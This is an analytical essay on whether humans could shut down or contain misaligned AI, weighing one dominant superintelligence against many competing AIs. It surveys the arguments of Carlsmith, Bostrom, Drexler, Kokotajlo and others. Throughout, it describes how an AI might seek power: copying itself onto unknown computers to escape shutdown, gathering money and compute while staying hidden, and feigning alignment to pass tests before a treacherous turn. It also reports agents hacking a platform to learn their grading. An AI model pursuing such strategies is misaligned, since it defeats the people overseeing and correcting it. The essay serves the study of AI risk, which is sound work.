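# One dominant superintelligence or many competing AIs: when could humans still shut down or contain misaligned AI?

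## What it means to correct a misaligned AI

Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns systems that might try to gain power over people. If an AI tries this, can people still stop it, and does that depend on whether it acts alone or among rivals? Early accounts mostly described one system getting so far ahead that nobody could switch it off. Later ones describe many AIs of similar ability that compete and cooperate with each other and with humans, where it is less obvious what a shutdown would involve.

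Misaligned AI is AI whose aims differ from what its developers or users intend, in ways that affect what it does. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from incompetence. If a system meant to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, that mistake alone does not make it misaligned, because it was pursuing the right objective. Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. For example, an AI in charge of an electrical grid might have a flawed objective that leads it, in certain storms, to send power to only one of two towns, harming only the people in the other. Carlsmith's concern is power-seeking, which means trying to gain or keep resources, access or influence that humans did not mean the system to have. The grid AI would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or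 resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith expects capable planners with flawed objectives to seek power by default, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective. He treats this as an empirical hypothesis and allows that training might produce planners that never consider seeking power.

### The six premises

Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and left in 2025 for the AI company Anthropic. His argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. The argument has six premises that together imply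 a catastrophe by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
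| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on this estimate. When he used low and high estimates for the same premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The numbers in the table are forecasts from 2021. If the first premise is now considered settled, removing its 65% raises the product to about 8%.

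McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported a more recent estimate, which covers the coming decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, attributed it to Evan Hubinger and added that he considers current risks low and that the figure applies to a future without proper safeguards. The estimate looks similar to Carlsmith's but is considerably more alarming, because killing everyone is a narrower outcome than disempowering everyone and ten years from 2026 is a much shorter period than the one he considered.

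The fifth premise matters most for the question of stopping an AI. If the fourth is true, deployed systems have already sought power and done about a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Whether this leads to permanent disempowerment depends mostly on whether people manage to stop it. Accepting the fifth premise means accepting that correction fails widely enough and for long enough that humanity never recovers. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at 40%, so even after that much damage, he thinks humanity will more likely than not escape permanent disempowerment. Some of the other 60% could be luck, for instance if the AIs' objectives never required that much power. Attempts at correction matter earlier too. Part of his doubt about the fourth premise is that warning shots, visible but survivable cases of an AI seeking power, might prompt people to act before the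 damage gets so large.

The sharpest disagreement with Carlsmith is about this same step. His appendix condenses the argument into three premises. The last is that deployed misaligned systems go on to disempower humans catastrophically, given that people can build such systems and that safe ones are much harder to make. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 20%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives it 95%, and 77% to the argument as a whole. Their gap on this premise is the largest of the three, though they also differ over how hard alignment is.

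### Correction, shutdown and containment

Correction means noticing that an AI is seeking power and preventing it from getting or keeping that power. In Carlsmith's easy case, a lab notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. In his hard case, an AI has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. People may know by then that the AI is seeking power, but they don't know which computers it has copied itself onto.

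Shutting down an AI means stopping every running copy that matters. In the Bitcoin wallet case, this presumably takes one decision by one organisation about computers it controls. Once the AI has spread, stopping ninety-nine copies out of a hundred may achieve very little, since the last one can copy itself again. Carlsmith suggests that removing them all might take an extreme technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Shutdown can therefore fail because people are unable to do it, or because they decide it would do too much damage.

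Containment means limiting what a running system can reach or affect. For example, banks might freeze the accounts an escaped AI uses, and companies that rent out computing power might refuse to serve it. The AI would keep running but get less done. Whether this counts as correction depends on how much power the AI keeps. Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans confine a misaligned AI to some limited domain and, in effect, share power with it. He thinks a world in this position is probably already in dire trouble, and he wonders how long such a truce would last. An AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to want more power, and it would keep having chances to gain it while it was running.

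Neither measure removes the cause of the misalignment. If a developer shuts down an AI and trains its successor by the same methods, the successor may well seek power too. A developer could sometimes correct an AI without shutting it down permanently, by retraining it or withdrawing its access to whatever it was misusing, but a retrained AI may have learned only to avoid detection.

Many outcomes also lie between full correction and the loss of everything. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of the report for Open Philanthropy, argued that correction would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed. Carlsmith replied that an AI might copy itself onto the internet and quietly earn money there, or persuade a company to act for it, and that people might never correct this, leaving it as one more of the many problems the world is already dealing with. One such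 case would not make the fifth premise true, but a steady accumulation of them could, which is why the words "in aggregate" are so important in that premise.

### Takeoff

How long people have to notice and respond depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Carlsmith distinguishes five things writers have meant by a dramatic takeoff. A fast takeoff takes little time. A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than one would predict from past trends. In a concentrated takeoff, one actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI itself, gains much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else. An intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth in which AI helps to improve AI. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which a particular system improves itself, uses its new abilities to improve itself further, and so on.

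People often treat these as the same thing, but any of them can occur without some of the others. Suppose five companies all take their models from human level to far beyond it within six months, and none is ever more than a week or two ahead. That takeoff is fast, but it is also distributed, because no company has a large lead. It is also continuous if progress had been accelerating toward that pace for years. The companies' AIs might be driving it by designing better chips and training methods, which would make it an intelligence explosion in which no single system improves itself. It could also happen without a feedback loop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power is already available when the software that can exploit it arrives, and capability jumps for that reason alone. Feedback loops can also gradually weaken and stop.

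Carlsmith assumes none of the five and thinks the risk is serious without them. Fast AI progress still makes correction harder because it leaves less time to learn from an incident and put a remedy in place. It can also turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability, since each month brings more progress.

### One system or many

In the single-system scenario, one AI, or one project's AI, gets so far ahead of everyone else that it can take over alone. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, which *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes as roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried.

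In the distributed scenario, many AIs of comparable ability compete for power with each other and with humans who use AI, and no one can win alone. Humans may still lose, because the AIs can together gain most of the power that matters even if none of them defeats the rest.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument for one dominant superintelligence, and Soares reasons in much the same way. He treats an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon as a different matter from one that makes a lot of money on the stock market. Carlsmith finds it plausible that one actor could turn a realistic lead into that kind of dominance, but his report does not depend on it. He gives the example of chimpanzees, which are disempowered even though no single human or human institution rules the world and people constantly compete with one another.

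Aschenbrenner, by contrast, saw competition as a check on misaligned AI. He argued that human society already consists of badly aligned agents that restrain each other. His examples were Amazon, whose interests differ from humanity's, and the Chinese state, which he described as misaligned, probably power-seeking and in command of an enormous military. He expected a misaligned AI to face other advanced systems too, many of which people could use against it. He suspected that predictions of an AI takeover tacitly assume that one AI gets far ahead of the rest.

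Carlsmith answered by imagining a world of very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so they hold each other in check as Aschenbrenner expects. But humans and the institutions that serve them can no longer compete with any of these AIs, so the balance does not protect people. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if humans and the tools they control also remain competitive. They might do so by building aligned AIs as capable as the misaligned ones, which Carlsmith would welcome but fears may be too difficult. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as control of computing hardware, existing military strength and AI tools that do not plan for themselves. He regards most of these as a temporary fix if they work at all. The dispute seems to be about whether rivalry among AIs is enough when humans cannot compete. Aschenbrenner's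 examples show that rivalry can restrain a powerful agent, but in each of them humans are still among the serious rivals.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both accept that an AI's ability alone does not determine whether it could gain power. Aschenbrenner grants that humanity would be doomed if someone in a garage could suddenly build an advanced system of the kind Carlsmith describes in a world otherwise like that of 2021. Carlsmith insists that an AI's success also depends on the constraints and opposition it meets. Better-than-human ability covers a huge range, most of it far short of omnipotence. An AI that hacks better than any person may still fail against the security of its time, which other AIs may have helped to build. By then people should also have better ways to detect and restrain AIs that misbehave. Other misaligned AIs may compete with it for the same money and machines, although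 Carlsmith allows that they might cooperate with it instead.

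## The argument that one system could take over alone

Later writers on takeover by a single AI mostly use the terms of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whether or not they agree with him. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every domain that matters. He thinks humanity's fate would come to depend on such a machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, but humans get to make the first move.

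In outline, he argues that once AI does the work of improving AI, each advance speeds up the next. Progress would become so fast that the leading project would pass through the critical range before any other entered it. The resulting machine would use its superior intelligence to gain power over the physical world, hiding its aims until it could win. It would then stop rival projects and anyone who tried to shut it down.

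### Having an advantage and using it

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what its holder could do given what everyone else has, not on what the holder wants. An AI agent has a unilateral DSA if it could take over without help from other AIs.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so a singleton need not be an AI or a tyrant. Countries could form one by agreement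 without anyone first gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and someone with a DSA could decline to use it.

The usual example of an unused advantage is the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, which closely follows Bostrom's chapter on the subject, attributes American restraint to distinctively human considerations and suggests that a dominant AI might face few such barriers. Commenters in *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of the same chapter, disagreed about whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at all. One argued that early attacks on Soviet cities could have won America the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would hardly have defeated it.

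A third commenter raised attitudes to risk. A government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination and destruction, but an AI that is indifferent to risk might accept it. Indifference to risk makes a takeover attempt more likely, but it also means that an AI might try before it has a DSA and fail visibly. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that an AI would not necessarily want power over the whole world, even if power would help it reach its goals. For instance, an AI with a small task and a short deadline would have little use for that much power.

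### Growth that feeds on itself

Bostrom describes the speed of AI progress with an equation, which *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, reproduces as dI/dt = O/R. Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (how much skilled effort goes into improving it), and R is "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve).

While humans do the research, O depends on staff and budgets. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, so that O is proportional to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R falls as I rises, perhaps because a smarter system finds improvements that people missed, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if R rises in proportion to I, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If R rises faster still, progress slows down. So feedback alone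 doesn't produce an explosion. Bostrom's argument also requires low recalcitrance, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* points out that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure. Without a unit for I, R is hard to measure too.

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared AI research to a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile dies away if each fission triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. AI research might likewise make modest progress for years and then cross a threshold because of one small change.

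The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people are too quick to infer from AI doing research tasks that it will improve itself explosively. In a note on Anthropic's figures on task automation, he argues that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that even automating the whole process need not speed up progress. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but they ship software only moderately faster and the gains for users remain unclear. He expects humans to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify well enough to hand over. However, he accepts that "full" recursive self-improvement could upset the balance that keeps humans in control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly stands by his general view of AI "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. He and Bostrom therefore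 disagree largely about whether AI will keep needing humans in order to improve.

If they do, progress could become fast enough to turn the front-runner's short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher in the discussion Grace hosted, agreed that very fast change would probably give someone a DSA, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. How long a lead must be and whether it would survive theft, copying and regulation are separate questions.

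### Turning ability into power

However capable an AI is, it starts as a program on somebody else's computers. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, summarizes the next step of Bostrom's case in one premise, that a superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. Most of the difficulty is in showing that it would have the physical means.

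Yudkowsky has long argued that one can predict the winner of a contest without predicting the moves. A chess amateur playing a strong engine knows he will lose but not how. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Soares, applies this confidence to humanity. Its central claim, as quoted in *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The reviewer is less sure. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made the point about power more cautiously on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants would "in principle, probably" have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

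Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way a single AI could take over. In their story, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises, the AI tries many routes to power and eventually releases a disease whose after-effects leave people dependent on it for cures. They stress that this is only an illustration, but even here the AI relies on humans to give it resources and cooperation that it could not simply take.

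Carlsmith examines what an AI would need to take over and what might prevent it from getting those things. It would need computing power early on, to run more copies of itself, run them faster and train successors. The AI might rent, buy or steal this computing power. But in an economy that runs on AI, other users want the same machines, and building more takes time because chip factories cost billions of dollars. Improving itself could be harder still. If its developer needed an enormous training run to create it, a better version may need an even larger one, although more efficient methods could reduce the computing power required. An AI might therefore survive on stolen machines but have far too few to make itself smarter.

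An AI could pay for much of this with money it earned by investing or selling services, or with money it stole. How much it could get depends on where it starts and who competes with it. In the discussion that Grace hosted, Christiano added that wealth is secure only as long as other people respect it. He thought governments were considerably more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than such a firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. An AI that gets rich legally still relies on courts and banks to recognise its property, at least until it can defend that property by force.

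An AI trying to take over alone also has to avoid attention. Banks, data centres, laboratories and governments monitor what happens on their premises or in their accounts. The AI might impersonate people or work through a shell company, but Carlsmith notes that scientific research and manufacturing need infrastructure that is hard to hide. The AI therefore faces a trade-off between growing and staying hidden. It might eventually be able to operate openly, if enough people support or tolerate it.

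An AI could get people to do physical work it can't do itself by paying them, making them promises, persuading them or threatening them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a project could gain a DSA through propaganda and persuasion alone, without physical attacks, cyberattacks or economic dominance. In the discussion that Grace hosted, several people debated a historical comparison, the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. A few hundred soldiers defeated empires of millions, but they had help from disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advised one side and was somehow in charge when the war ended. If he is right, an AI would need much less strength of its own, but it would need a conflict to exploit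 and a faction that trusts its advice.

A takeover would require fewer human workers as automation spreads. Carlsmith thinks an AI could control automated factories, laboratories, vehicles and weapons more easily than ones that depend on human staff, and he considers general-purpose robots and flexible manufacturing especially important. The amount of automation in place when an AI attempts a takeover depends on earlier, ordinary commercial and military decisions, so this constraint, unlike the others, is likely to weaken even if no AI is trying to weaken it.

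People who expect a rapid takeover think intelligence would matter most in developing new technology. A superintelligence might design weapons or production methods that nobody else can match. But some research requires physical experiments, and faster thinking does not make a cell culture grow faster. Better experiments and simulations would save some of that time. The AI would then have to manufacture what it had designed, perhaps after building the tools to make the parts, and people would probably notice a factory for a new weapon.

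These resources can substitute for one another. An AI with money can rent computers, and one with enough robots needs people less. The constraints also reinforce one another, since a laboratory costs money, needs staff and attracts attention. To succeed, an AI has to gather enough of everything before people stop it, or become strong enough that discovery no longer matters. An advocate of the single-system picture would answer that a superior planner will choose whichever route has the weakest constraints, possibly one that no human has thought of. That is a reason not to feel safe just because every known route looks difficult, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would have a route in every situation.

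Comparisons with other species don't settle this either. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. A lone human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans became dominant through groups that accumulated knowledge and technology over a long time. An AI could use that knowledge from its first day and run many copies that work together closely, so it might become dominant much faster. It would still compete with human organisations that have the same knowledge and already own most of the equipment.

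### When others have powerful AI too

The engineer Eric Drexler accepts that AI may acquire astonishing abilities but doubts that they would necessarily let one system dominate. His Future of Humanity Institute report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, such as finding software flaws far faster than any human team. It becomes a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the ability of the rest of civilisation combined. If banks and power companies use equally good AI to find flaws in their own software, an AI that attacks them has the supercapability but not the superpower.

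Bostrom defines a superpower so that at most one agent can have it at a time. Drexler rejects the assumption that a superintelligent agent would arrive in a world without comparable AI. He expects companies to automate AI research piece by piece and to sell many specialised services, including security and strategic advice, before anyone builds a general agent with goals of its own. He can't imagine a plausible case in which one confined system has more AI capability than the world outside it.

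That would give people time to prepare. Some AI systems would design attacks while others designed defences, and the tests would deliberately favour the attackers. People would then install the resulting defences in advance, give them far more resources than they seemed to need, and keep watching for anyone assembling dangerous physical capabilities. Drexler thinks a world prepared this way could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share human values, even if nobody had learned to align them.

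The main reply to Drexler comes from his own report, where he concedes that using AI to speed up AI research could open a large gap between first and second place, which could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Proprietary research tools that improve quickly would have the same effect. His safe world also depends on preparation that nobody manages to obstruct and on advanced services that do what their users want. In a later commentary, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he writes that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". His argument therefore explains well what could prevent a superpower, but the world has to build those defences before the first such agent arrives.

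*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further than Drexler. It argues that humans are powerful because of their technology rather than their biology. AI should therefore be compared with people who also use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but unlike Bostrom, they think institutions can prevent a very capable system from acquiring dangerous power. As in other kinds of engineering, operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

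They also think games give a misleading idea of superintelligence. Chess rewards fast, sequential calculation, but many other outcomes are partly random, so extra intelligence soon stops helping. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. This directly challenges Yudkowsky's claim that one can predict the winner. But the prediction about persuasion matters less than it first appears, because an AI seeking human help can often make helping worthwhile. An engineer who accepts a well-paid contract from an unknown client isn't acting against his own interests as far as he can tell.

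Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a human playing chess with an AI's help can hardly do better than defer to it. If more activities become like that, "people using AI" will increasingly mean AI making the decisions, and the comparison will reassure people only if the AI on their side is trustworthy. They reply that real work differs from chess and that businesses have good reason to avoid poorly controlled systems. This may be true of most businesses, but one careless developer could be enough for a takeover if the rest of the single-system argument is right.

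Part of their optimism comes from how slowly organisations adopt technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, objects that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies, let alone easy to control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) now clearly distinguish AI's effect on jobs, which slow adoption limits, from misuse, where an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything. They say the danger from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb the attacks. The same presumably applies to a misaligned AI, which can use a capability as soon as it has it.

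Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got internet access during an evaluation and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The incident counts against assuming that a leading developer's controls will reliably hold, but it is very weak evidence that one system could take over, because hacking a company is a small part of what a DSA requires.

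### Waiting until it can win

While people can still correct a misaligned AI, it has good reason to behave well, because open resistance would get it retrained or shut down. Once it is strong enough to resist them successfully, it acts on its real aims, which its earlier behavior may not have revealed. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn.

Good behaviour could even help a misaligned AI gain the power it needs. Carlsmith notes that an AI with long-term goals would want its developer to deploy it, because deployment brings influence. If it understands what the developer is looking for, it can be useful, pass the tests and appear to share human values. Developers know about this possibility, and he expects weaker systems to show crude versions of it. But learning to detect crude deception is poor preparation for detecting it in a system much cleverer than its developers.

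A passed test becomes weaker evidence of alignment as the AI gets better at recognising tests. Suppose that half of all new systems are misaligned and that aligned ones always pass. If a misaligned system passes one time in five, a pass lowers the chance that a system is misaligned from 50% to about 17%. If it passes nineteen times in twenty, a pass lowers the chance only to about 49%. Because more systems pass in the second case, the developer may conclude that its safety methods have improved.

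Bostrom illustrates this kind of mistake with a story in which early AI systems in vehicles and weapons cause accidents through poor judgement, and smarter versions cause fewer. People learn from long experience that smarter AI is safer, and they go on believing it until a system is smart enough to plan a takeover. The lesson had been true until then because the earlier failures came from incompetence.

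Hidden aims make an AI hard to correct because people have to notice a problem before they can fix it. Hidden aims also take away the warning shots that might persuade people to act. Carlsmith expects a serious failure to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build and use less nuclear power. If an AI causes no such failure until it can take over, these responses will come too late. There might never be a long period of clumsy power-seeking to learn from, because an AI that understands why power is useful may be close to understanding how to avoid getting caught.

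Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers have already observed some deception in leading models, and AI can help them find more. If they learn to interpret a model's internal workings, they will also have evidence that the model cannot fake just by behaving well. It is encouraging that current systems deceive clumsily, because this gives researchers real examples to study, but it is weak evidence that a much more capable system would be clumsy too.

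If the AI already has a DSA, the last step, blocking its rivals and its own shutdown, needs little further argument. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to prevent others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise describes how whoever builds superintelligence first could forcibly stop every other AI programme and make the lead permanent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that a system smarter than any human would anticipate people trying to turn it off if it misbehaved, and would prepare for that. But it would have to prepare, for example by copying itself onto other computers, while people could still switch it off, and they might catch it.

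## How large a lead is needed, and whether it would last

One AI can dominate the others only if they are too far behind to stop it. Bostrom judges how likely that is by comparing how long takeoff lasts with how far apart the rivals in a technology race usually are. He found that in the strategic races of the twentieth century, such as those for the atomic bomb and the satellite, the runner-up typically trailed by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States.

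Suppose two AI projects are six months apart. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the first project finishes long before the second begins. If it lasts twenty years, the two takeoffs overlap almost entirely, and the first project may never get far ahead. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible if takeoff lasts some months or a few years. Most of the later argument concerns this middle range, and much of it is about whether the six-month lead would last.

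### Why leaders rarely run away

The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small team's single AI might improve itself, within weeks or even hours, from something unimpressive into something that could take over the world. Hanson mostly accepted that growth could be fast, and had argued that machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks, but he doubted that so much of the growth would happen in one place. When farming and later industry sped up growth, the pioneers did well, but other people copied them and traded with them, and no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world.

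They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into design to matter most. He pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains but achieve vastly more. A team that found the last missing insight could take a large lead at once, and it would gain little from trade, because AIs of different designs couldn't easily use each other's knowledge. Hanson expected capability to depend on a huge stock of particular facts and skills, more than any small team could assemble, so he thought AIs that shared this content would beat AIs that didn't.

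Neither of them described large language models very well. Developers make these models from enormous amounts of text and computing power, using broadly similar designs, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But one model learns law, programming and chemistry together. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so the sharing that Hanson's argument relies on involves far fewer parties than it does in an ordinary economy.

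Christiano made a related case in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only by comparison, since it still means growth of about 19% a year. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely capable one. The slightly worse AI will already be very valuable and widely used, so its successor will arrive in a world with many AIs that are nearly as capable. He expected self-improvement to follow the same pattern, with AIs that are mediocre at AI research speeding it up a little before a brilliant one appears.

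His answer to the chimpanzee comparison is that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so it could miss large improvements in that ability for a long time. AI developers deliberately look for useful abilities, so if an easy change would make a model far more useful, several companies are probably already looking for it. This makes a sudden jump by one project less likely, but it leaves open whether a modest lead could be enough once progress is very fast.

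### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in it. He still put the chance that one project or one AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at 30% or more.

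He started from military history, where a single warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He borrowed chess's Elo scale, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten, and guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. From such cases he concluded that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He admits that he is no historian, and the German example is weaker than it looks, because an army sent back to 1910 would have lost the fuel supplies and trade it depended on.

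Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did before. If progress runs a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show that a project can get this far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

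Hoarding technology helps a leading AI project only while the technology stays secret. England tried to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would do better, since it has far fewer people to watch than a national economy and needs to keep its secrets for only a few years. He expected research to speed up much more than leaking and spying, which still depend on humans and their institutions. Even though Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. He also thought investors or governments would support a leading project through several years without profits.

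In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" as progress accelerates. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At the speed-up he had assumed, however, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below his thirty-year threshold.

He also thought the other projects would find it difficult to join forces against the leader, because AI research depends heavily on a small number of talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did succeed would in effect be another project, and might gain a DSA itself.

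About a year and a half later, Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 90 ideas its rivals lack and the rivals find 30 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone starts innovating ten times faster, the rivals find 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas put the project 0.3 years ahead. It would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

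He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If the leader instead makes only 10% of the new discoveries it uses and gets the other 90% from public research, that research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance may still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

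To illustrate the difference with numbers, assume capability doubles once a year at first and each doubling takes the same number of new ideas.

| Pace of progress | Capability doubles every | A lead that stays at 3 months makes the leader ahead by a factor of | A fixed hoard, worth 3 years at the original pace, now lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 months | 1.19 | 3 years |
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 1.41 | 18 months |
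| 4 times faster | 3 months | 2 | 9 months |
| 12 times faster | 1 month | 8 | 3 months |

A steady lead in time therefore becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. A fixed hoard, by contrast, puts the leader ahead by a factor of 8 in every row, because three years of yearly doublings and three months of monthly doublings are both three doublings. With faster progress, the leader keeps the same advantage in capability but has much less time to use it. That is a serious loss if the leader needs to build factories or weapons, since construction may not speed up as much as research.

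A commenter raised a version of this point, asking whether a decisive strategic advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and agreed that there was probably a better model than his. His original argument still fails, because it needed acceleration to make an ordinary lead decisive, and if the leader's hoard of ideas stays the same size, acceleration doesn't increase the leader's advantage in capability.

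He still believed that the necessary lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up, and that a DSA was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also quoted Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily".

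A project's starting size matters because the thirty-year figure comes from great powers, which already controlled a large share of the world's resources. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, and it would have to double about seventeen times to match the whole. Kokotajlo answers that a corporation, probably one already controlled by its own AIs, wouldn't have to fight the American government because it could capture it through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". By then he had become less interested in decisive strategic advantages than in points of no return, which might come earlier. He also found something like Christiano's account of many systems failing together more plausible than a takeover by one.

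### When AI does the research

If AI took over the research, the leader would produce more of its own progress. Today a front-runner uses ideas from universities, competitors and former employees of competitors. A company whose own AIs made most of the discoveries would depend less on these sources, and a discovery made entirely by software inside one data centre is easier to keep secret. Kokotajlo's comparison to two cars would then fit better than the comparison to wind.

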